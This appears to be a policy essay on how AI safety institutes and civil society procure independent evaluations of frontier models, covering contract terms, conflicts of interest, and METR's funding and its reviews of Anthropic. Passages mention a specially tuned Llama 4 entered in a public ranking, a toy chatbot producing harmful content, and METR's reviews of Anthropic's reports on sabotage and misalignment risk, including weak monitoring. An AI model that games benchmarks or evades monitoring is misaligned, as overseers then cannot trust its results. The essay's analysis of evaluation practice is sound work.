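The new tests will be private to the Commission. This protects against developers training a model on the questions, either deliberately or by accidentally collecting them from the internet, which would make a good score reflect memory instead of ability. Secrecy also avoids the controversy over FrontierMath, most of which OpenAI could see. But outside scientists can't check whether the questions are fair, and a developer that disputes a finding may not be able to see what its model got wrong. Running public tests as well would give the Commission some protection against these problems, since a large gap between the two sets of scores would need explaining.

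The non-profit FAR.AI announced in February 2026 that it would lead Lot 1. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), promises threat models, benchmarks and "assessments of frontier AI models" over three years. Three subcontractors, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp, add expertise in threat modelling, CBRN weapons and building tests. SecureBio (2026) will supply existing biological tests, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to fill gaps. It will also have experts take the tests so that the Commission can compare models' scores with theirs.

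The work on sociotechnical risks went to Technopolis Group, a consultancy. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names TNO, Algorithm Audit and several other partners, and says the project will run to the end of 2028. Technopolis had earlier helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice for general-purpose models. That experience is useful, but a firm that worked on the rules is now designing tests to enforce them. This falls short of the complete separation that the simplest version of Leicht's proposal suggests, although helping officials as a paid contractor isn't the lobbying that worried him.

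### Ingredients, labour and verdicts

Most of these purchases were of tests or materials for them. FutureHouse and Deloitte supplied evaluations and benchmarks, the bounty paid for tests and scaffolds, and the American agreements are for tests to be written as needed. Other contracts, above all Prolific's, paid for people's time. Imperial College was to supply both by helping to design a trial and then running it.

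None of the notices describes an institute paying an outside firm for a public verdict on a named model. Faculty's survey of selected products came fairly close, but its findings were meant for the institute's own models of how attackers operate. Gray Swan's earlier British contract to measure models' safeguards also came fairly close. FAR.AI's work may come closer still if the AI Office orders assessments of particular models, but the Commission, not FAR.AI, will decide whether a developer has broken the law.

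The institutes have written their own findings. In November 2024, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. To test its cyber skills, the American team used Cybench, an existing set of tasks, while the British team compared the model's results on public tasks with its results on privately developed ones. Suppliers may well have made some of the test material.

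The institutes have adopted only part of Leicht's idea. A company that writes test questions for a fee is the kind of ordinary supplier he had in mind. It never has to declare a model safe or dangerous, so it has less opportunity to please a donor or a future client. But the institute takes on most of the work that Leicht wanted evaluators to do, and readers have to trust the institute's staff instead.

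Suppliers can still influence the result by choosing how hard the questions are and what the rubric counts as a dangerous answer. A model will look more capable under a rubric that gives a mark for each correct step than under one that requires a complete, working procedure. Detailed guidance to Deloitte helps, provided the institute's staff know enough chemistry and biology to notice a bad rubric.

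The institutes also share a few suppliers. Deloitte works for the British institute and the American centre, and SecureBio works for the American centre and the European Commission. SaferAI reviewed the British institute's methods and then joined the European consortium. This overlap is hard to avoid with so few specialists, and it may help governments compare results. But if two institutes reach the same conclusion using questions from the same supplier, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because a flaw in the questions would affect both.

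The British cyber and autonomy contract drew 18 bids, while the chemistry contract drew three, the biology contract four, and the Imperial trial and the Prolific contract two each. A buyer with two or three bidders has little room to insist on strict terms, and even less to drop a supplier whose independence is in doubt.

### How long the purchases took

The table shows how long buyers took to choose a supplier or start work once bidding had closed.

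| Purchase | Bids due | Next recorded step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| British evaluation fund (Smarter Society) | 9 October 2024 | Award, 21 October 2024 | 12 days |
| British infrastructure study (RAND Europe) | 5 December 2025 | Award, 19 December 2025 | 14 days |
| British survey of safeguards (Faculty) | 16 September 2024 | Work began, 11 November 2024 | 56 days |
| American chemistry and biology agreements | 17 June 2025 | Award, 14 August 2025 | 58 days |
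| EU sociotechnical risks (Technopolis) | 25 August 2025 | Work began, January 2026 | Four to five months |
| British chemistry and biology tests (Deloitte) | 13 September 2024 | Signature, 10 February 2025 | 150 days |

These figures leave out the time spent preparing and advertising. Counting from the first public notice, the Deloitte contract took 181 days and the American agreements took 114. SecureBio's order came 64 days after those agreements. The European tender had opened by mid-July 2025, so the whole process took about half a year. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025) gives the tender's deadline as 25 August.

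Developers release new models faster than that. OpenAI released o1-preview, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024, the day before bids for the Deloitte contract were due. By the time Deloitte signed, Anthropic had released its upgraded Sonnet, the two institutes had published their report on it, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a reasoning model with open weights.

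A government therefore has to buy in advance, because it can't hold an open competition each time a developer announces a model. With a question bank or a panel of volunteers already in place, an institute with good staff can test a new model in days or weeks. Standing agreements help with tests that need outside experts each time, so the American ordering agreements and the European on-demand services are more useful than their modest budgets suggest.

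Tests bought in advance go out of date. A question bank specified in August 2024 was designed for the models of that summer. If later models answer nearly everything correctly, the institute learns only that their abilities exceed what the test can measure, and it needs harder questions. The European contracts run until about the end of 2028, so they depend on the contractors writing new tests throughout and on the AI Office noticing when it needs them.

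Politics can cause delays as well. NIST warned in its 2025 invitation to bidders, *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities*, that it didn't yet have the approvals required under President Trump's "Department of Government Efficiency" order. It could cancel the competition if the approvals didn't come, and bidders would have to bear their own costs. A large contractor can absorb that risk more easily than a small non-profit.

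Awarding a contract without a competition is faster but still requires some steps. In June 2026, DSIT gave the firm Avella Security a short contract to avoid a break in security support for the British institute. It published three notices, the last 20 days after the first (DSIT, 2026).

Outsiders had less chance to compete for the quickest British purchases or to object to them. FutureHouse had no competitors for its contract, and DSIT chose Smarter Society from a purchasing list within 12 days. The department published the Smarter Society award notice on 9 October 2025, a year after bidding closed and six months after the contract ended.

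## Contract terms that protect independence

When an institute rather than the developer hires the evaluator, this changes only one of the factors that independence depends on. The evaluator may still sell most of its work to developers, use a method someone else chose, or need permission to publish. An institute can write and check a separate contract term for each factor: who selects the evaluator, who pays it, who sets the question and the method, who controls publication, and what other work and investments the evaluator and its staff have.

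*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent if evaluators can use their own judgement and report what they find, without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the infrastructure. Evaluators must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and keep doing so over time. By this definition, an institute that provides the computers and funding can also threaten independence.

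Evaluators have proposed their own minimum terms. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, RAND and SecureBio, published *AEF-1*, by Conrad Stosz, Karson Elmgren and colleagues. As Adan and colleagues summarise it, evaluators need to put open-ended queries to the model and, ideally, examine its internal workings. They also need enough time, enough computing power for exploratory tests, and control over the scope, the methods and how results are presented. *AEF-1* adds that payment shouldn't depend on the findings and that evaluators should disclose their conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Several of its authors work for evaluators, so the list includes terms they want as well as duties they would accept.

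### Selection and payment

The developer shouldn't be able to choose its examiner or veto one it dislikes. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company could challenge an assignment only by documenting that the examiner has a conflict of interest or lacks qualifications. The proposal assumes a different funding system, but an institute could put the same clause in its contracts.

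Being chosen by a public body doesn't make an evaluator independent if it depends on developers for its income. Scale AI, whose main customers were developers, announced its selection by the American institute under the title *First Independent Model Evaluator for the USAISI*. A few months earlier, Bansal and Maini (2024), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, had used the company as their example of a private evaluator with conflicts of interest, which they thought could bias evaluations even when the evaluator acts in good faith. In June 2025 Meta, a developer, bought 49% of the company. A contract should require the supplier to report a change of ownership, and should let the institute cancel if a developer buys a stake.

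The usual payment protection is a fee that doesn't vary with the result. Kalkar and colleagues propose paying evaluators when they reach agreed milestones, such as finishing data collection or delivering the final assessment. They also rule out paying more when evaluators find more failures, since that would reverse the bias.

Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts, shows that even a well-drafted payment arrangement can secure only limited independence. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust. The trust holds the members' contracts, and its trustees must consent before a contract ends early, so Meta would struggle to punish a member for an unwelcome decision. But the Board still relies on Meta to top up the trust, so Meta can decide whether the Board continues. An institute has similar power over an evaluator whose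 funding it renews one year at a time.

Evaluators can also receive money from a developer's staff. AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, has raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI industry insiders, according to The Decoder. A disclosure clause that covers only payments from companies would miss gifts like these.

### The question, the method and the right to publish

In a public contract, the institute should normally set the question, because it knows what decision it has to make. It is harder to decide who should choose the method, because an evaluator with complete freedom may produce results that the institute can't compare with earlier ones, but one that follows a script supplies only labour.

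Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a plan before testing starts, recording the question, the version of the system, the proposed methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators can change the plan later if they give reasons, and their report separates the planned tests from those added during testing. This lets evaluators follow a surprising lead, and readers can tell whether the evaluators kept changing the test until they got a particular answer.

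An evaluator can help design a test and still depend on others to run it. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several governments' institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili, and became co-authors of the report. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing and analysis, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. In the 12 African evaluation projects they also examined, evaluators who controlled the design but not the computing, data, funding or model access had at most partial independence. Although this finding follows partly from the definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests, the dependence is still a practical problem. An institute can reduce it by letting its contractor keep the test outputs and by reserving computing time for reruns.

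Publication terms deserve the closest reading. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes an arrangement in which the developer has a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions. The evaluator keeps editorial control and can say whether a redaction affects its conclusions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. "Commercially sensitive" could cover many unfavourable findings, since news that a model's safeguards are easy to defeat would presumably hurt sales. Someone other than the developer therefore has to see the full text and judge the redactions, as METR did with an Anthropic safety document.

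Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public still learned the purpose and dates of the assessment. The evaluator would have full editorial control over the report, but outsiders could not read it. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but the paper acknowledges that readers could mistake the announcement of an assessment for a sign that it found no problems. A public buyer should at least receive the findings, even if the developer blocks their publication.

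The institute itself may not want an evaluator's findings published. The American centre has already stopped publishing its reports on particular models, and a strict confidentiality clause would prevent a contractor from publishing its own findings instead. The contract could allow the evaluator to publish a summary after a set period, such as 90 days, unless the institute gives a written security reason for delay.

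### Other work and shareholdings

Under *AEF-1*, anyone who directly owns equity in the developer, or has an immediate family member who does, should take no part in evaluating it. Brundage and colleagues would bar only lead auditors from holding direct equity and let others on the team take part if they disclose it. They warn that many experts own such shares and that former employees of private companies can't easily sell them. Index funds are a further complication, because a person who holds one may own a small stake in a developer without choosing to.

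An evaluator could comply with an institute's equity rule by putting someone with no shares in charge while a subcontractor with large holdings does the work. Brundage and colleagues call this a "front" and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing. An institute could also extend its equity rule to everyone who designs, runs or scores the tests. Even that rule would not cover advisers such as Dan Hendrycks, who worked for xAI for a dollar a year.

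It would also miss people hoping for a job at the developer, who are common in a small field. For a year after leaving their posts, senior American bank examiners can't take pay from a bank they examined, and senior auditors face a similar limit on taking financial posts at their clients. Charnock and colleagues suggest comparable cooling-off periods for AI evaluators, as well as rotating staff between assessments. But cooling-off periods make recruitment harder, and rotation means a new team has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning.

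The same organisation also shouldn't both advise a developer and audit it. A firm that helped to design a model's safeguards would be judging its own work, and could lose a consulting client if it reported poor results. Kalkar and colleagues would forbid evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. Their precedent is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which stopped American auditors from selling certain other services to companies they audited.

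Evaluation will be hard to separate from advice, because an evaluator that breaks a safeguard has to explain how, and the developer will naturally ask how to fix it. Explaining the weakness and retesting the fix seem harmless, but selling the fix doesn't. The clause also has to cover affiliates. Otherwise, a consultancy could technically comply by keeping its audit and advisory businesses in separate companies with the same owners.

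### Rules that public buyers already have

Most American federal agencies buy under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR). Its *Subpart 9.5* (2026) sets out how officials should identify, evaluate and resolve contractors' organisational conflicts of interest. It applies to non-profit evaluators as well as for-profit ones, and says conflicts are more likely in consultancy and other professional services.

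In 2022 Congress ordered an update of these rules. A proposed version in the Federal Register (2025) names three types of conflict. "Unequal access to information" means that a bidder has useful information its rivals can't get, perhaps from an earlier government contract. "Impaired objectivity" matters most here, because it includes a contractor that has to judge one of its own clients. "Biased ground rules" arise when a company helps to write the specification for a contract it then tries to win. Kanzawa and Irvine explain in *Organizational Conflicts of Interest at the Federal, State, and Local Levels* that hiring someone who worked on the specification can have the same effect. That could easily happen in a field where institutes and evaluators recruit from each other.

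The proposal would have substantially revised the conflict rules and moved them to another part of the FAR, according to Schwabe's *Understanding the Proposed Updates to Organizational Conflict of Interest Rules*. The text that took effect in March 2026 still had them in their original part.

SamSearch's *FAR 9.505-3—Providing evaluation services* explains that the FAR's section on "evaluation services" covers firms that assess offers to the government, and stops them from judging their own or a competitor's offer without safeguards. The section would matter if an agency hired an evaluator to help it choose which model to buy. For an ordinary safety test, the contracting officer must rely on the general rules, which don't limit how much of a contractor's income may come from the company it tests.

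The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors, works under a stricter law. Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1978, requires would-be contractors for research, evaluation and technical support to disclose all relevant information about possible conflicts of interest. The commission can't sign until it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that contract conditions have avoided it. If it can't avoid the conflict, it may sign only if doing so is in the best interests of the United States, and it must then reduce the conflict as far as it can. Its standard contract clause has also barred a contractor working at a licensee's site from doing similar work for that licensee until a year after the job ends. An AI institute could copy this clause almost word for word, replacing "licensee" with "developer".

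In 2020 the European Commission hired BlackRock, a very large investor in banks and energy companies, to study how banking rules should treat environmental and social risks. The European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for not examining BlackRock's conflict of interest more rigorously and suggested tightening the EU's Financial Regulation. The 2024 version of the regulation defines a "professional conflicting interest" as past or current work that affects a firm's ability to perform a contract independently, impartially and objectively. The Commission can reject a bidder that has one.

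Deciding how much past work is too much still requires judgement. FAR.AI leads the AI Office's work on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and Brundage and colleagues also name it among the organisations that test how well AI systems' safeguards resist attack. If a developer paid for such a test last year, the Commission would have to decide whether that disqualifies the supplier, calls for a condition in the contract, or simply shows relevant experience.

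### What the rules would cost one evaluator

Suppose an evaluator earns £4 million a year, including £1.4 million each from Developer A and Developer B. It then wins a one-year, £0.5 million contract from an institute to test Developer A's new model.

The evaluator's income rises to £4.5 million, and the two developers' combined share falls from 70% to 62%. Developer A still provides 31%, nearly three times as much as the institute. The institute pays the same fee whatever the result, so the evaluator's financial incentive comes mainly from future business. If the evaluator thinks a damaging report has a 20% chance of losing it Developer A as a client, the report's expected cost is £280,000 in next year's income.

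The hope of another institute contract gives the evaluator a reason not to be lenient. But to offset the £280,000, the evaluator would have to believe that a lenient report had at least a 56% chance of costing it the next £0.5 million contract. An institute that can't repeat the test itself is unlikely to catch leniency that often. The evaluator may well be honest anyway, out of principle or concern for its reputation, but those motives don't depend on the institute's payment.

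Stricter terms would change the sums as follows.

| Terms | Income in the contract year | Share from Developer A | Share from Developer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No institute contract | £4.0 million | 35% | 35% |
| Institute contract with no further rule | £4.5 million | 31% | 31% |
| Developer A limited to 15% of income | £3.65 million | 15% | 38% |
| No work for Developer A during the contract | £3.1 million | 0% | 45% |

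The 15% limit comes from other professions, where a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees is considered a threat to its independence. Brundage and colleagues suspect that AI may need a higher figure because so few companies build the most advanced models. To take a £500,000 contract, the evaluator in this example would have to give up about £850,000 of work for Developer A. To keep all of Developer A's business and stay within the limit, it would need a total income of £9.3 million. Even the institute would exceed a 10% limit on every client, because it provides 11% of the evaluator's income.

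A ban on parallel work stops Developer A's payments for a year, but the evaluator can still hope to win Developer A back as a client afterwards. The ban also leaves the evaluator getting 45% of its income from Developer B, which might welcome a harsh report on its rival.

An exclusion period covering the year before and the year after the contract would prevent the evaluator from quickly returning to Developer A. Over three years, the evaluator would lose £4.2 million of work in exchange for £0.5 million. Worse, it would have to give up the first £1.4 million before it knew whether it had won the contract.

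Few evaluators would bid on such terms at that price, even though these figures are revenue, not profit, and staff who stop working for Developer A could find other customers. The institute would have to pay £1.4 million for a £0.5 million job to keep the evaluator's income at £4 million under the ban on parallel work. The British institute could afford that for a few important tests, but the American centre, with its much smaller budget, couldn't do it often.

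### Whether strict rules would leave anyone to hire

One objection to strict independence terms is that there are already barely enough evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes together employ only a few hundred people full time to evaluate the most advanced AI. They estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research has 15 to 20. The same few organisations test models for several developers, so an institute can't easily find an expert team that has no developers as clients. Some of the British contracts already attracted few bidders. Charnock and colleagues conclude that excluding everyone with earlier connections to a leading developer would be impractical and undesirable.

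This is a strong argument against long exclusion periods and low revenue caps, at least for now, but a much weaker one against the other terms. Fixed fees and publication rights exclude nobody. Equity rules exclude individuals rather than whole organisations, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of developers could still do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors. The ban on selling advice would force some firms to choose between that work and evaluation contracts, but the specialist non-profits could probably accept it more easily than the big consultancies.

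Many expert evaluators share friends, professional networks and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff, and Kalkar and colleagues fear that this produces a "monoculture" in which nobody thinks to ask certain questions. Strict independence rules might bring in security testers or laboratory scientists who know less about language models but have no ties to the developers. They would need training, and their first tests might be worse.

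An institute can also set different terms for different jobs. Someone who writes biology questions for a bank that many models will face has little opportunity to favour one client but could leak the questions to it, so confidentiality matters more for that work than a revenue cap. A team that spends three weeks trying to break a named developer's safeguards can go easy on that developer undetected, so a ban on parallel work is worth paying for. Institutes might also enlarge the pool of eligible evaluators by announcing strict terms a couple of years ahead and promising steady orders, since some evaluators might then decide to work only for public buyers.

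For now, institutes will sometimes have to hire an evaluator with a conflict of interest because nobody else can do the work. They can publish that reason with the results, and pay a second team to repeat the tests that the evaluator's other client most wants to pass.

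## Civil society bodies as buyers and funders

Leicht wanted civil society groups to buy evaluations alongside government institutes. Few have done so, but bodies outside government and industry have commissioned tests of consumer goods and cars for decades. These bodies have had to deal with hostile manufacturers, shared laboratories and the question of who pays.

### How kettles and cars get tested

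The German federal parliament set up Stiftung Warentest, the country's best-known product tester, in 1964. The foundation's staff plan each test, buy the goods anonymously in shops and hire independent laboratories to test them to the foundation's specifications. Trained people pose as customers to test services. Stiftung Warentest carries out more than 170 investigations a year, publishes grades from "very good" to "unsatisfactory", and takes no advertising.

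According to the magazine Monocle, the foundation earned €41 million in 2015, 90% of it from sales of its magazines, books and online content. The federal government added €5 million, partly to make up for the advertising the foundation turns down. Each test cost up to €50,000. Because the foundation used about 200 laboratories around the world, it can drop one it distrusts, which is much harder for an AI institute that gets two or three bids.

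Manufacturers have a say before testing starts. They hold six of the 18 seats on an advisory council that can veto planned projects, and consumer representatives and independent experts hold six each. Industry specialists also sit on advisory boards for particular tests, and BDI, the federation of German industry, has published tips on how to prepare for the meetings. A manufacturer can ask for the finished article a day before it goes on sale, when there is still time to write a press statement but it is too late to negotiate the grade.

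German law gives the foundation considerable protection. In a 1975 case about ski bindings, the Federal Court of Justice held that free speech protects comparative tests if the tester is neutral and competent and tries to be objective. But the foundation lost a later case after it graded a Ritter Sport chocolate "unsatisfactory" in 2013 because it believed that a flavouring labelled as natural was artificial. The Munich courts stopped it from repeating the claim, which it had inferred and not proved. An AI tester would run a similar risk if it made claims about how a developer trained a model after seeing only the model's answers.

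Euro NCAP, which has rated the safety of new cars since 1997, has a wider set of backers, including several European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers. Members pay for some of the crash tests, and carmakers can pay for tests of their own models. Carmakers that pay must still accept Euro NCAP's published protocol and a laboratory it has approved.

Some of those laboratories also do development work for carmakers, so a strict limit on income from the industry might exclude them. These ties matter less than they would in AI, because the protocol fixes details such as the speed of the car and the position of the dummies, which leaves a laboratory little room to favour a client. An AI evaluator has much more room, because it decides how hard to test the model.

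Carmakers complained at first that Euro NCAP's standards were too severe for any car to earn four stars, then the highest score for protecting occupants. A Volvo earned four stars within months. Carmakers now advertise good ratings, which gives them a reason to help with tests before a car goes on sale. The ratings have no legal force, so a dealer can sell a zero-star car that meets the legal minimum. The published protocol is probably Euro NCAP's best defence in a dispute, since a carmaker can check whether the laboratory followed it.

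Euro NCAP buys cars from dealers where it can and otherwise picks them from the maker's production, so that nobody can prepare a special car for the test. AI testers need a similar safeguard. In April 2025, Meta entered a specially tuned version of its Llama 4 Maverick model in LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes. The version that people could download ranked far lower.

### Buying a chatbot off the shelf

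Anyone can test a released chatbot much as Stiftung Warentest tests a service, by opening an account and posing as an ordinary customer. Several campaign groups did this in 2025:

- U.S. PIRG, a consumer group, tested toys with built-in chatbots. A teddy bear called Kumma, which ran on an OpenAI model, discussed sex and explained where to find knives. The manufacturer withdrew the bear, at least for a while, and OpenAI cut off the company's access.
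- Common Sense Media, a children's charity, worked with Stanford researchers to test companion chatbots, including Character.AI and Replika. It concluded that nobody under 18 should use them.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-olds on ChatGPT and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. It then sent the same questions repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for programmers, and judged 53% of 1,200 answers harmful.

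The groups mostly ran these tests themselves, so the tests are better evidence that civil society can test models than that it will hire evaluators. The results also depend heavily on method. OpenAI could fairly object that the 53% figure doesn't measure what a child would see, because children don't use the programmers' interface. A laboratory with a published protocol might have avoided that objection.

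Unlike a kettle manufacturer, a chatbot's developer can change the product overnight without changing its name, so a grade may be out of date before the magazine reaches the shops. The developer can also close a tester's account for breaking terms of service that forbid some safety research. Models with open weights are closer to ordinary goods, because a tester can keep a copy and try removing the safeguards. A civil society buyer needs the developer's consent to test a closed model before its release or without its safeguards.

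The more serious tests also cost more. The British institute's contract with Prolific works out at roughly £80,000 to £125,000 a study for participants, excluding test design and analysis. Stiftung Warentest's most expensive tests cost less than that in total. Parents might subscribe to a magazine that graded chatbots for children, but tests of whether a model helps novices in a virology laboratory need a donor or a government. Few people seem likely to pay to read the results, especially since the tester would have to leave out the most dangerous details.

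### Who pays METR

Donors already pay for much of this work in AI, although they usually fund an organisation rather than order a particular test. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $22.7 million in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Funders*. That is more than twice the American centre's annual budget, but the grant was for general support and may cover several years, and Epoch AI does much besides evaluation.

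METR is the most important case because it combines donors' money with unusually deep access to developers. METR lists among its supporters the Audacious Project (a funding scheme housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. The British AI Security Institute has also contributed. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk that people lose control of AI. METR hasn't accepted money from AI companies.

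METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies, a rule that seems to have become stricter. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, said in a forum post that it was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. The stricter rule probably costs METR donations. Barnes wrote in the same post that METR needed more money to recruit researchers because AI companies were offering such high pay. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR told donors it could use about $5 million in 2026 for each of its main lines of work.

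METR does accept free use of developers' models, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text for which developers charge. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these tokens are worth millions of dollars and that an organisation that takes them isn't financially independent. METR can't spend tokens on salaries, and Gyges doesn't suspect it of reselling them. But if a developer stopped supplying them, METR would have to pay a large bill or run fewer tests. Donors or institutes could remove this dependence by paying for the tokens at the normal price.

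Gyges has other objections. METR shares a research centre with some developers' staff and has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Coefficient Giving's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Coefficient Giving and now works at Anthropic, is married to Anthropic's president. METR received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR but admits to having no proof.

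The social ties are more worrying than the financial ones, because METR can't end them by turning down money. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. This would cost little relative to METR's budget and be more convincing than METR's own assurances.

### What METR said about Anthropic

METR's published work is the best evidence of whether an evaluator that takes no fee speaks more freely. In 2026 it repeatedly reviewed Anthropic's own reports on the risks from its models. In March, METR (2026) criticised the reasoning in a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might carry out sabotage. In May, METR (2026) found that another report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models automating research. Anthropic planned changes to both reports, and METR updated its reviews to account for them.

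The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do that much damage, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

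Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after hearing its comments. They based the review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they couldn't check the underlying evidence. But that version contained examples missing from the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

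An evaluator can therefore criticise a developer sharply even when the developer holds a veto. METR also kept its access after the criticism. Anthropic gave a METR team employee-like access in October, after reading the harsh reviews of March and May.

It is harder to say how much of this candour comes from METR's refusal of fees. Publishing flattering reviews would hurt METR's reputation, but it would hurt a paid evaluator's too. No paid evaluator reviewed the same report, so no direct comparison is possible. Published reviews may also give too favourable a picture, since the public might never hear about a review that a developer had vetoed. Anthropic could accept the October review because it agreed with the main conclusion. A review that found high risk would have been a much harder test for both sides.

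METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came closer to that test in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for speeding up AI research. The second finding is more awkward for Anthropic, which decides for itself when its models have crossed a threshold.

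METR had much deeper access for this work, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the material could help other developers move faster. The agreement let METR report that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

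Refusing a fee doesn't help with this problem. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, had warned about it in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that the science of loss-of-control risk is too immature for outsiders to simply verify a company's claims. There are no settled methods for measuring the risk, so other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. If they can't, they have to rely on METR's judgement, and its donors and friendships then matter much more.

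### Donors with agendas

METR's reviews are evidence against the crudest version of the suspicion that donors who fear AI get the alarming results they pay for. METR agreed twice in three weeks that the risk from Anthropic's models was low, which a group whose donors wanted alarm would have had little reason to do. But donors also influence which questions evaluators ask. METR studies loss of control because it and its supporters think that danger is important. Someone more worried about chatbots giving bad medical advice will find little in its reports, even if they are honest.

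Groups with other concerns have their own agendas. Common Sense Media tested companion chatbots while campaigning for a California bill to restrict children's use of them. It also had a partnership with OpenAI, so a suspicious reader could accuse it of bias for or against AI companies.

One reply is that buyers with different agendas can check one another. If a child-safety group, a consumer magazine and a donor worried about human extinction all commission tests of the same model, comparing their results should show whether one of them has exaggerated. Having several buyers also makes it harder for a developer to silence criticism by breaking off relations with one of them.

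This works only if the buyers differ from one another, and at present many of them don't. Coefficient Giving funds Epoch AI directly and has supported METR at least indirectly, and the study of 519 evaluations found the same concentration across the field. Two evaluators with the same donor may disagree, but they are less likely to notice a danger that the donor has never thought about. Funding from consumer groups, insurers or trade unions would add more variety than another grant from the same group of donors.

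The buyers also have to test the same thing in a comparable way. Otherwise each will publish its own score, and readers will choose the one they like. Euro NCAP avoids this by having governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and insurers agree on a protocol before crash testing begins. Civil society groups could do the same for released chatbots fairly soon, starting with a shared set of conversations in which testers pose as teenagers.

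A buyer can't easily check another buyer's findings when they depend on evidence inside a company. Repeating METR's November assessment would require Anthropic's permission, whereas anyone can repeat Common Sense Media's tests for the price of a few subscriptions.

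## The case for testing inside government

A government, unlike a donor or a consumer magazine, can give an evaluator permission to read classified research on biological weapons. Some researchers therefore conclude that institutes should run the most sensitive tests with their own staff. Leicht's outside suppliers would then do only the less sensitive work.

### What other dangerous industries do

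*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines who inspects other high-risk industries as a guide for AI. It compares nine inspection systems, eight American and one European, covering aircraft, medical software, radio equipment, company accounts, credit ratings, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors.

For each system, they recorded who develops the checks, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also scored how "critical" the checks were, using a rough measure for each of four factors:

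- the harm that outsiders could suffer, based on Britain's National Risk Register
- uncertainty about the risk, based on the length and maturity of international standards
- the cost of verifying a company's claims, based on how invasive the checks are
- the sensitivity of the information, based on official secrecy rules.

Governments did more of the checking themselves where it was more critical and where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, officials are heavily involved at every stage. For radio equipment, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and officials check only the auditors.

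Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step procedure. The government first asks how critical a check is, then who has, or could efficiently build, the staff, skills and access to do it. It then chooses the kind of auditor that fits both answers. Critical checks go to a public body or to specialists it appoints. Private firms can do the others, especially when there are many checks and little secret information.

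Applied to AI, the procedure gives institutes a direct role in testing for serious risks when the tests need sensitive information and deep access to a model. Deep access can mean full access to the model's internal workings ("white-box" testing) or partial access to them ("grey-box" testing). Private evaluators could run "black-box" tests, in which they see only the model's inputs and outputs, and audit developers' governance and security. Public bodies would accredit these evaluators and penalise poor work.

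The study describes how governments divide the work but doesn't measure whether the division improves safety. Stein and colleagues acknowledge this, and assume that inspection works best when the type of inspector suits the risk. But an arrangement can also last because it suits the industry. Aviation is also not a pure example of government inspection, since some of the officials the study counts oversee outside people and organisations that do certification work for the government.

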